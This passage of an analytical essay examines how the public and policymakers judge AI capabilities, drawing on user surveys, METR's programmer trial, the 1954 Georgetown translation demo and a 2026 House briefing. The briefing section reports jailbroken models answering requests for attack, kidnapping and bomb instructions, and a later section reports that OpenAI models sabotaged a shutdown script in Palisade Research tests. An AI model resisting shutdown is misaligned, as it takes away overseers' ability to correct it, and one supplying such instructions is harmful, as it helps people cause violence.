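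Karpathy's own opinion of agents changed within months. In October 2025 he considered them far from reliable and said the models were amazing but "still need a lot of work" (Fortune, 2025). By the following March he hadn't written a line of code himself in months (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*). If one of the best-informed people in the field had to revise his view that quickly, someone who last tried a chatbot two years ago has little basis for judging what AI can do now.

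### How many people pay

The large majority of ChatGPT's users don't pay, though the share who do has grown:

| Date | Paying users | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 35 million on Plus or Pro | About 5% |
| February 2026 | Over 50 million consumers | About 6% |
| December 2026 | Over 100 million, including business plans | About 8% |

The first row comes from Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025), the second from Search Engine Land, and the third from Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Faisal notes that the last two aren't directly comparable because the December figure adds business plans. OpenAI also had over 9 million paying business users in February. If we include them, the total rose from about 59 million to 100 million, an increase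 of roughly 70% rather than a doubling.

Only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to Bank of America data cited by Michigan Public. The data come from the bank's own customers' transactions, so they exclude people whose employer or university pays for their access. Some of those people use a strong model at work and a free one at home, and their opinion of AI could depend on which one they think of when a pollster calls.

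Pew found that about half of American adults use a chatbot. If few of them pay, free products probably supply most of the public's firsthand evidence about AI. But that doesn't prove that free users underestimate AI, and neither Shumer nor Karpathy cites a survey comparing the beliefs of paying and free users. Karpathy relied on his X feed, where people who laugh at chatbots or are amazed by them are more likely to post than people with no strong opinion.

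### Against the best AI of autumn 2026

Whether free users underestimate AI also depends on what they think it can't do. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anyone who had concluded from a free chatbot's poor arithmetic that AI could contribute nothing new to mathematics was badly wrong. Ordinary use was unlikely to correct that belief, since almost nobody asks a chatbot to prove a famous conjecture and few people could check the answer.

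It is much more reasonable to doubt that AI can do half a day's skilled work unsupervised. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a November 2026 report from OpenAI, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of its internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring model training for problems, but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

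The median OpenAI researcher also used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 120 times what a Plus subscriber pays in a month. Even with that much use, the agents failed to finish more than half of these tasks without help. A free user who expects AI to fail at such work about half the time is roughly right, even if she bases that expectation on seeing a much weaker product fail at something else.

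The same report can be used to check one of Shumer's predictions. He wrote that if AI "even kind of works today" on a task, it would almost certainly do the task nearly perfectly in six months. Fast Company Middle East called this extraordinarily unlikely and advised readers not to believe that AI can do something well until it does. At OpenAI, the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, which is very fast progress but still far from nearly perfect. Shumer was mostly writing about apps, contracts and spreadsheets, which may be easier than research at an AI company, but he did not limit the prediction to them. However, someone who had followed the magazine's advice in March would have been unprepared for how much more the agents could do by October.

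People who pay more don't see the whole frontier either, because some of the strongest models are available only inside the companies that made them. A Pro subscriber paying $500 a month is also judging the best AI by a weaker product. Her product is closer to the best than a free user's, but she may be less aware that stronger models exist.

### Does heavier use correct beliefs?

As a remedy, Shumer recommends spending an hour a day getting AI to do something new, and promises that people who do this for six months will understand what is coming better than 99% of those around them. Karpathy was responding to a post claiming that how awed people are by AI is "perfectly correlated" with how much they use it to code. Even if that is true, it doesn't show which causes the other.

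Some of the earlier evidence is discouraging. Regular users were no better than other Americans at saying how a chatbot produces its answers. In the study by He and colleagues, people who used AI often or paid for it were no better than others at predicting GPT-4o's choices. Neither result shows how well people judge how much work AI can do, so heavy users could still be better at that.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, ran the best-known trial of whether experienced people can judge what AI does for them. In early 2025 it recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them about 20%. The tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI.

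These programmers used AI for hours on work they understood thoroughly, and they still got even the direction of the effect wrong. Programmers quickly find out whether their code runs, but they do each task only once, so they never learn how long it would have taken the other way. Waiting for an agent may also feel easier than writing code, which could make the time seem shorter.

The 19% figure is now out of date because it describes tools from early 2025, as Eadicicco notes. It also covers only programmers working on code they already knew. METR later tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that it could no longer get a reliable answer. Many programmers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, which would make AI look less useful than it was. METR thought AI was probably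 speeding programmers up by then. But the first trial also found that programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed, and better tools don't change that finding. Programmers who now report enormous gains may be right, but their own impression isn't enough to show it.

To test the claim about free chatbots directly, researchers would randomly assign people a stronger or weaker model and later ask both groups what AI in general can do. No well-known study has done this. Morabito and colleagues had people work with one of six models, but they asked only about that model, and the sessions lasted only three tasks.

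Such a trial would need at least three groups to test Shumer's explanation against Karpathy's. The first would keep the free chatbot, the second would use the strongest model for its usual questions, and the third would use that same model as an agent, with help applying it to long tasks. If Shumer is right that a poor product holds free users back, the second group's opinion of AI should rise considerably. If Karpathy is right that everyday questions hide most of the progress, the second group's opinion should rise only a little, and the third group's much more. The researchers would also have to ask about specific tasks with known success rates to learn whether people's judgments had become more accurate or only more favorable.

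## What lawmakers and officials conclude from AI products and demonstrations

Lawmakers and officials mostly know AI from the same chatbots as everyone else, but researchers and companies also give them demonstrations. The people who give a demonstration choose what the audience sees, as Tesla did in its 2016 video. A 1954 demonstration of machine translation is a useful first case because we know how it worked, what its makers predicted from it, what the government later spent and how the predictions turned out.

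### The 1954 translation display

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian into English at IBM's headquarters in New York. Scientists and US government officials watched an operator who knew no Russian punch sentences onto cards, and a printer typed the English within seconds. The computer translated more than sixty sentences. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the experiment "an unqualified success". The next day, the story made the front page of the New York Times and several other papers.

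In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructed how the program worked. Its dictionary held 250 Russian words, stems and endings, each with one or two English equivalents and number codes. Six rules used these codes to swap words, choose between two meanings, or leave out or insert a word.

For example, the dictionary gave the verb *yavlyayetsya* two translations, "appears" and "constitutes". The program chose between them by checking the code of the word before the verb. It printed "appears" if the code was 241 and "constitutes" if it was 242. The linguists had given 241 to "Vladimir" and 242 to "understanding", so the computer correctly produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" and "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions". But Russians can also use this verb to say that someone *is*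 the director. If that someone were Vladimir, the program would still have printed "appears", because the choice depended only on the code attached to his name.

Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". Hutchins thinks the program could have translated more sentences like these if the linguists had added words to the dictionary. But for the dozen or so sentences on general subjects, the linguists had written codes specifically to make those translations come out right. None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative. Newspapers tended to quote the general sentences, which readers could judge more easily, so the public mostly saw the weakest evidence of how the program would do on a new text.

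Reporters were also impressed that the operator knew no Russian. This showed that she wasn't helping the computer, but the linguists who prepared the dictionary knew Russian and knew which sentences would be used.

### Three to five years

Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist who led the project, said computers might well be translating important kinds of text in several languages in "five, perhaps three years." Plumb (1954) reported in the New York Times that IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected a machine built specially for translation in three to five years. The Christian Science Monitor predicted that machines would translate "all languages with equal aplomb" within a few years.

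The experiment's limits were public. Dostert said that it wasn't yet possible to put in a Russian book and get out an English one, and he called the display "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. Newspapers reported that the program had only 250 words and six rules. Similarly, in Singer and Jenness's driving experiment, people overestimated what a car could do even though their training material had described its limits accurately. The Kitty Hawk comparison was also a forecast, since it suggested that researchers only had to improve a design that already worked.

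Dostert's estimate of the remaining work should have made people suspicious. He told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, an average of 200 words per rule. The demonstration used six rules for 250 words, or about 42 words per rule. According to IBM's press release, the linguists had picked these six rules because they had a broader effect than any others studied, so the remaining rules should have covered fewer words each, not almost five times as many. Dreyfus described this problem, in which researchers solve the easiest part first and then assume that the rest will go as quickly.

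### How much of the funding came from the display

Hutchins writes that the "immediate result" of the display was money for Georgetown from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million after that. This is hard to accept because *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of ALPAC, a National Academy of Sciences committee set up to review the field, dates Georgetown's first grant to June 1956, almost two and a half years after the display. The first three grants total $411,600, so this appears to be the same money. Dostert's *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research* (1957) confirms that work at Georgetown continued only "on a very limited scale" until the first grant.

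The government had also become interested before the display. This timeline combines ALPAC's list of grants with House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1951 | CIA scientists discuss a translating machine with a researcher at MIT |
| June 1952 | CIA representatives attend the first conference on machine translation |
| January 1954 | IBM and Georgetown hold the display |
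| October 1954 | The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives MIT $18,700 |
| Early 1956 | The CIA and the NSF agree that the NSF will administer a research program |
| June 1956 | Georgetown receives $100,000, of which $65,000 comes from the CIA |

The 1954 grant to MIT was the first federal grant for a machine translation project, according to See (1964). It came nine months after the display, though MIT had taken no part in the display. Hutchins credits the display with starting research at MIT and several other places, but the House committee traces MIT's work to a memorandum that the mathematician Warren Weaver circulated in 1949.

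Officials had another reason to fund machine translation research. *The Dostoevsky Machine in Georgetown* (2016) describes machine translation as partly a response to a "perceived crisis" over the rapid growth of Soviet science. American agencies wanted to read Russian journals and had too few people who could. They might have funded the research even without IBM's demonstration.

The demonstration may still have influenced American funding indirectly, through the Soviet Union. Dmitrij Panov, who ran the Soviet Institute of Scientific Information, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw a demonstration. His colleagues then built their own system, and in 1956 the Soviet Academy of Sciences announced that a computer had translated English into Russian, acknowledging the link to the American experiment. Dostert wrote that this announcement "was not unrelated to" the renewal of support in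 the United States. He had an obvious interest in saying his experiment had mattered, but the timing fits his claim.

By 1965 the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and closely related work. Georgetown received roughly $1.7 million, less than a tenth, and the largest sponsor was the Air Force. The January 1954 display probably helped Georgetown win its share and made the field more respectable. It is much harder to show that seeing or reading about the display led officials to spend most of the $20 million.

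### The 1966 report

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It printed several of the Georgetown experiment's sentences beside the output of four newer systems, which had translated an article on space biology. The old sentences were easier to read. One of the new systems, which was essentially Georgetown's, turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets" and left many Russian words untranslated. In a separate test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than people who read human translations.

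The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that it treated the 1954 sentences as a standard for later systems without recognizing how artificial they were. The objection is a little unfair, because the committee described them as translations of "simple, or selected, text" and said that such results had no practical significance. But someone who only glanced at the two sets of samples could easily have concluded that machine translation had got worse in ten years, when the newer systems were attempting a much harder task.

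ALPAC also found that the United States had more translators than it needed, which officials couldn't have learned from the demonstration. An official who correctly judged what the computer could do might still have wasted money on it by overestimating the demand for translations.

Disappointment had set in before the report. Nelson (1967) wrote in Science that sponsors had become more pessimistic over the previous four or five years and had cut their spending. Yet Georgetown's project director told him that "freely usable machine translation" would arrive within four or five years, about the same wait Dostert had predicted thirteen years earlier.

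Some scientists already found machine translation useful. At the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 of them regularly read unedited translations from Russian because these arrived much faster than human translations. They wanted to know what a paper said and didn't mind bad grammar. So whether officials had overestimated the technology depended partly on what they wanted it for, although Dostert's forecast had clearly not come true by then.

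### The 2026 briefing on unprotected models

Unlike the 1954 display, which encouraged its audience to expect great benefits from a new technology, a closed briefing on April 22, 2026 showed members of the US House of Representatives the dangers of AI. The House Homeland Security Committee held the briefing with the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a Department of Homeland Security research center, and invited all House members. They could type questions into AI models that lacked the usual safety protections. Nickel (2026) reports in *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* that the presenters used both American and foreign models but concealed the models' names.

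NCITE also gave reporters a comparison in which its researchers had asked a protected model and an unprotected one to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The protected model refused, while the other gave instructions. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, said he had asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans said that unprotected models had answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb. Andy Ogles was struck that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access".

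The comparison was useful evidence about misuse because it showed that a refusal can come from a model's safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Someone who has only seen ChatGPT refuse a dangerous request might think that AI can't answer it, when a different version may well comply. A lawmaker who judged AI by the ordinary product would therefore underestimate the danger of misuse.

A fluent answer may be wrong, and few members of Congress could tell a workable plan for a nuclear bomb from an unworkable one. Even a correct answer may add little to what a determined person could find in a library, and that person would still need uranium. Typing questions into a model for a few minutes can't show how much danger it adds. To measure that, researchers would need to have experts grade plans written by people with the model and by people with only a search engine.

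Members drew broader conclusions from the briefing. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* quotes Ogles as concluding that AI was advancing very quickly and that Congress was "light years behind". He may well be right, but seeing what some models could do on one afternoon didn't show him how much they had improved. Members had other reasons to think so. Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from public release that month because it was so good at finding security flaws, and the same week both Anthropic and OpenAI gave the committee's staff classified briefings on their new models.

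August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary" and said that "guardrails need to be attached". The demonstration only partly supports that conclusion. The protected model refused, so safeguards made a difference, but unprotected versions were in circulation anyway. A law requiring companies to build safeguards into their products wouldn't by itself stop people from using those versions. Congress would also have to decide what to do about models that people modify after release, which is probably a harder problem.

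Members told reporters that the briefing had given them new urgency about regulating AI. Axios mentions one proposal from the following days, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to create a federal framework for AI, but doesn't connect it to the briefing. The bill was very likely in preparation before the demonstration, since it appeared only days later. Garbarino and Obernolte had also been discussing a series of private meetings with AI executives, so the demonstration was at most one influence among several.

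The four members quoted in these accounts were all Republicans, although the committee had invited both parties. They spoke just after an alarming session, and nobody appears to have asked members about AI before it or a month later. Their comments show that some lawmakers drew general conclusions from the briefing, but not how many did or whether those conclusions lasted.

A meeting six days earlier shows how much lawmakers' conclusions can depend on the example they have in mind. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on the website of Representative Dave Min's office, describes a House subcommittee's discussion with AI executives, academics and companies that use the technology. After hearing how one company had automated work in its factories, Eric Burlison said it was "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen" and later asked how congressional districts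 could attract AI firms. Others were thinking of Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, and Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Both men are Republicans and were at the same meeting, so neither party nor occasion explains the difference. But they may have already held these views and remembered the examples that fitted them.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

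Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials in counties, cities and townships. They questioned 524 officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022. These are the main changes:

| Belief | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
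| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who support regulation | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who support regulation | 75% | 84% |

The 18-point rise in overall support for regulation is about six times its standard error, so it almost certainly wasn't due to chance. Support rose by 25 points among Republicans and 9 points among Democrats, which narrowed the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. Part of the reason for the difference is that more Democrats already supported regulation. The proportional declines in the share who didn't support it were much closer, at 36% among Democrats and 44% among Republicans.

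The surveys can't show whether using ChatGPT convinced officials that AI had become powerful and that the government should step in, because there was no comparable group of officials without ChatGPT. Other events that year could also have changed officials' views. Companies released GPT-4, the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and chatbots from Microsoft and Google. News coverage also increased greatly, and it could have changed the minds of officials who had never used a chatbot.

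Support may also have been growing already, but we can't tell from only one survey before ChatGPT. If support had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, new developments between the surveys would account for only about 8 of the 18 points. Asking officials whether they had used ChatGPT would have helped show its effect, though early users probably differed from the others to begin with.

Although Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences, they think it reasonable to expect further large jumps in support for regulation as AI advances. That is possible, but they are predicting it from a single jump. ChatGPT may have had such an effect because it was the first chatbot that most people noticed. If so, later models could change fewer minds even if they are much better.

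The survey also asked about AI's effects rather than its abilities. An official could become more pessimistic because she thinks AI is more capable than she had assumed, or because she has seen it make things up and worries about misinformation. Across both years, 69% of officials expected AI to increase misinformation and 83% expected more surveillance. Officials could have given either answer whether they overestimated or underestimated the technology.

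Expectations about AI also don't seem to determine what officials want to do about it. Democrats and Republicans had similar views on most of its risks and benefits, but Democrats were more likely to support almost every policy that would regulate it or soften its economic effects. Officials' general views about government probably matter a good deal. Even if a demonstration convinced members of both parties that AI is dangerous, they might still disagree about the remedy.

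Just over half of these officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Most (57%) also thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to learn more.

### Stories and facts in state legislatures

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran an experiment to test what makes state legislators pay attention to AI. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering nearly every state legislator in the US. The emails invited legislators to an online seminar on AI policy.

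The researchers randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Two told a story, two gave expert information with a fact sheet, and two only described the think tank. In each pair, one email was about economic and international competition and the other was about ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, as Schiff and Schiff explain in a summary of their study.

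Compared with the email that only described the think tank, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Stories worked about as well as expert information, but the difference is too small to show that they worked better. Whether the email was about competition or ethics also made no difference.

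Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence about cause and effect than the surveys of local officials or the reactions to the House briefing. But Schiff and Schiff measured only whether someone clicked on a link, registered for the seminar or attended it. In their summary they call stories "just as persuasive as expert information", but these measures don't show persuasion. A legislator might open the story about Williams because she finds it convincing, doubts it or wants to know whether it could happen in her state. In many offices, the person who clicked was probably an aide.

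If a single case attracts as much attention as a fact sheet, advocates have little reason to prefer the fact sheet, and legislators may see more cases than error rates. One wrongful arrest shows that a facial recognition system can fail and that police can act on its mistake, but not how often either happens. The result doesn't show whether legislators generalize too far from such cases. Researchers could test this by sending the same kinds of email and later asking legislators how often they think such systems make mistakes.

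Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The first finding is discouraging because legislators with few staff have the fewest other ways to check whether a striking story is typical.

### What policymakers use themselves

Many policymakers in Washington now have firsthand experience with AI. In 2026 the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that six in ten said they used AI at least once a day. In Pew's survey of the general public, about a quarter of adults used a chatbot every day, though the questions differed.

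In the Penta survey, 27% of respondents said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% to 57%) and less likely to say they didn't use it in their daily work (5% to 13%).

Penta gave these figures exclusively to Axios, which doesn't explain how the firm found its respondents or whether they resemble policymakers as a whole. People who like AI may have been more willing to answer a survey about it. The results also combine elected members with staff and agency officials, so they don't show how many members of Congress use AI. And as Gallup's survey of the public showed, people who say they don't use AI often use products that contain it.

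If the figures are roughly right, policymakers use chatbots for many of the same everyday tasks as other users. Their most common uses were background research (42%), writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%). According to Karpathy, AI's recent progress is hardest to see on such tasks. An official who has a chatbot summarize bills every morning may become good at judging its summaries, but she learns almost nothing about how well an agent can write software or break into a computer network.

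Axios suggests that the difference between the parties could affect how lawmakers understand and regulate AI. The survey can't test this, because the reported results don't link respondents' use of AI to their beliefs about its abilities or their views on regulation. Penta could make a future survey much more informative by asking policymakers which products they use and what they think the best AI systems can do, then comparing those expectations with measured results.

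## How AI use and knowledge relate to public support for regulation

Large majorities of Americans want rules for AI, but people can support rules whether they overestimate or underestimate AI. Public support for regulation therefore doesn't show what people think AI can do, as was also true of the local officials surveyed before and after ChatGPT came out.

### Two reasons to want rules

People may support AI regulation because they think AI is powerful or because they think it is unreliable. A woman who reads that AI agents can break into company networks may want the government to test the most capable models before anyone can use them. A man who has seen a chatbot invent a court case may want to stop his bank from letting a chatbot decide who gets a loan. Both would say yes if a pollster asked whether the government should regulate AI.

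People who support AI regulation for different reasons could react differently to the same news. Suppose 80 of the 100 adults in a town want regulation, 50 only because they think AI is powerful and 30 only because they think it is unreliable. In a second town of 100 adults, 30 want it only because they think AI is powerful and 50 only because they think it is unreliable, so a poll finds 80% support in both. AI products then become more accurate, and half of the people who worried about reliability stop wanting rules. Support falls to 65% in the first town and 55% in the second, a difference that no one could have predicted from the poll alone.

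Many people probably have both worries, since an agent that can move money is more dangerous if it also makes mistakes. Others want rules for reasons mostly unrelated to what AI can do. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years. The 45% of Americans who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database may well care about what the database contains, even though they have little reason to fear that the chatbot will outthink them.

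People who see one product fail may also want rules for all similar products, including the good ones, because they expect the others to fail too. In experiments on algorithmic transference, people expected one state's benefits algorithm to fail because another state's had.

### Rules that might separate the two beliefs

Questions about particular rules should reveal more than questions about regulation in general, because each belief gives people a stronger reason to support some rules than others:

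| Rule | Reason for someone who thinks AI is powerful | Reason for someone who thinks AI is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| A pause on building stronger models | Strong | Weak |
| A license for the most capable models | Strong | Weak |
| A legal right to deal with a person | Weak | Strong |
| Labels on what AI has made or decided | Strong | Strong |

Support for labels on AI content is a poor test of how capable people think AI is. One person may want a label on a video because AI can fake a politician's voice perfectly, and another may want one on a news summary because AI gets facts wrong. Support for licenses is also a poor test if the pollster compares them to the approval of medicines. Drug regulators check that a drug works as well as that it is safe, so a person may support licenses because they doubt that AI works.

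In a poll released in June 2026, Johns Hopkins University researchers asked 2,122 US adults about a legal right to deal with a person instead of AI. More than 73% wanted this right in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). Support was high in both parties and among people with the most positive view of AI, and daily users backed it too, which surprised the researchers. If people wanted the right mainly because they thought AI was unreliable, those with the most positive view of AI should have been much less interested. People may instead want someone who will listen to them, or someone they can hold responsible for a bad decision.

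Support for pausing or banning AI doesn't reliably show what people believe AI can do either. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 1,098 US adults that asked separately about slowing AI development and banning advanced AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with banning AI that is smarter than humans averaged 4.66, while agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction averaged 3.86. Many people who supported the ban were probably thinking of something less drastic than extinction.

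The best predictor of support in that survey was how risky people thought AI was. When perceived risk was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary), support for slowing AI was 0.49 standard deviations higher and support for bans was 0.59 higher. But three of the four questions about risk were only about whether robots or AIs may be harmful to the respondent, to people in the USA or to future generations, so people who agreed could have been thinking of a system that seizes control of a power grid or of one that misreads a scan.

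### The Future of Life Institute's test

A survey can show how beliefs about AI's abilities relate to support for regulation only if it measures both in the same people. The most direct attempt is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the polling firm Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute. The institute is a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. The firm questioned 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The sample was weighted to match the population, and the margin of error was 2.2 points.

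People taking the test said whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would have it within 2 to 3 years, in 4 to 9 years or in 10 or more years, or would never have it. They could also say they weren't sure. Many people knew that AI can recommend films and products and translate correctly. Many also agreed with the answer key that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half were right about AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer about its ability to act to avoid being shut down.

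Bryson Gillette sorted people into three groups by score and compared the groups' views on two imagined kinds of AI. "Expert-level" AI performs as well as skilled human experts on a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI far exceeds the best people at virtually all mental tasks.

| | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 16 | 12–16 | 8–11 | 0–7 |
| Share of adults | 24% | 61% | 15% |
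| Human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Concentration of power is a good reason not to | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Superhuman AI should never be developed, or only once confirmed to be safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |

High scorers were 31 points more likely than low scorers to count extinction as a good reason, and 23 points more likely to say that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is confirmed safe, or should never be developed. People who got the hardest questions wrong were underestimating AI. The results therefore fit the idea that people who know how much AI can do want more caution than people who underestimate it.

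The published figures for high scorers' views on expert-level AI add up to 109%, so one of them must be wrong. They show 71% wanting it only after confirmation of safety or not at all, 20% ambiguous and 18% in favor of continuing as now. If the first figure were 62%, the total would be 100% and the figure would match the average for all adults. High scorers would then differ from moderate scorers by only about 4 points, rather than 13.

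### People who use AI the most

High scorers used AI about as often as other adults. People who used it every day had views closer to those of low scorers, with 39% of each group supporting unrestricted development of advanced AI. Support was 46% among people who said they had advanced or expert knowledge of AI and 52% among people who worked in AI or machine learning.

These groups also supported regulation. The most popular approach among daily users was to regulate AI like other software, and among AI workers it was slow, heavily regulated development. At least 52% of AI workers must have supported heavy regulation, since it was their most popular option, so some must have supported both heavy regulation and no restrictions. Perhaps they thought either would be better than the current situation, or perhaps they agreed with whatever option they were shown.

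Self-described experts may also know less than they think. In July 2026, researchers led by Rutgers University gave 5,154 US adults a different test, in which they marked 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, daily users averaged 49% correct and the whole sample 48%, about what guessing would produce. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that use seems to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. Confident people may also be more inclined to use AI.

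The Annenberg survey also compared people by how much they used AI. It counted them as heavy users if they had used AI "many times" or almost every day in the past month:

| | Never used AI in the past month | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
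| The government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |

Heavy users were 25 percentage points less likely than non-users to expect a negative effect, but only 8 points less likely to say the government had done too little. They were also the least likely to say it had done too much. So most people who use AI a lot and feel fairly good about it still want more regulation. The 8-point gap could be due to chance, though an earlier wave in the spring, with mostly the same people, found a 10-point gap between light and heavy users. Party mattered more than use, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little.

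In the 2023 data, people who more often encountered AI, or news and stories about it, were less supportive of slowing it down, though not clearly less supportive of bans. But after Bullock and colleagues controlled for trust and perceived risk, people with more exposure were more supportive of slowing AI. This suggests that their lower support came from trusting AI more or thinking it less risky, and that using AI doesn't by itself reduce support for regulation.

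### What else could explain the results

Some respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey may not have been paying attention. Someone who clicked at random would almost certainly get a low score, and would also be less likely to call anything a good reason for or against something. Low scorers were indeed, on average, 8 points less likely than high scorers to call a benefit of superhuman AI a good reason to develop it, and 25 points less likely to call a risk a good reason not to. If carelessness lowered both figures by the same amount, it would explain about a third of the gap on risks.

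A harder problem is that some answers in the key are open to dispute. Whether AI can deceive people or resist being shut down depends on what "can" means. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, reported that during tests some OpenAI models had sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. That supports the answer "already can", but someone who has only used a chatbot to plan meals might reasonably say that no AI she could buy does this. There is no agreed test for the question about genuine emotions. AI may also have gained some of the abilities it lacked in October 2025, which would make the key out of date.

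These items also make the test partly a measure of worry. A person who fears AI is more likely to believe that it deceives people and resists shutdown, and both beliefs count as correct answers. She would then appear among the high scorers who see extinction as a good reason to stop, even if she had simply assumed the worst about AI. One way to see how much this matters is to score people only on harmless abilities, such as translation, and check whether the gap remains. Bryson Gillette hasn't published such a comparison.

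The institute's interest in the result shows most clearly in the descriptions that people read. Before answering questions about superhuman AI, they read that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks". The text wasn't one-sided, since it also said that proponents expect enormous benefits. Because everyone read the same descriptions, the wording is more likely to have raised concern overall than to have created the difference between groups, though careful readers may have taken in more of it. People also had to imagine an AI that was powerful by definition, so doubts about today's products had little bearing on these questions.

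High scorers were older and better educated than other adults. Of the high scorers, 47% were 55 or older and 53% had been to college, while 78% of low scorers had not. Older people were also more cautious about superhuman AI. Among adults who wanted it never or only once it was confirmed safe, 45% were 55 or older, compared with roughly 39% of all adults. This implies that about 75% of older adults and 57% of younger ones took this position. Even if no low scorers were 55 or older, that difference would account for only about 8 points of the 23-point gap that Bryson Gillette found between high and low scorers. Education probably explains less, because people who took this position had about the same education as everyone else. But income, party and attention could also contribute, and the published results don't adjust for several of these factors at once.

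In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 used AI more than older adults did, but were also more likely to expect it to harm themselves and society.

### What Americans said in 2026

About two-thirds of Americans say AI is developing too fast. In a February survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 63% said this, 2% said AI was advancing too slowly, and 16% weren't sure. An October AP-NORC poll found 64%, as reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A person can think AI is moving too fast because it is becoming dangerously capable, or because companies keep releasing products that don't work properly.

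Public feeling about AI has barely changed in a year. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. A year earlier, the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%.

Two September polls asked more directly about AI as a threat. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Both fears imply a belief that AI is quite capable.

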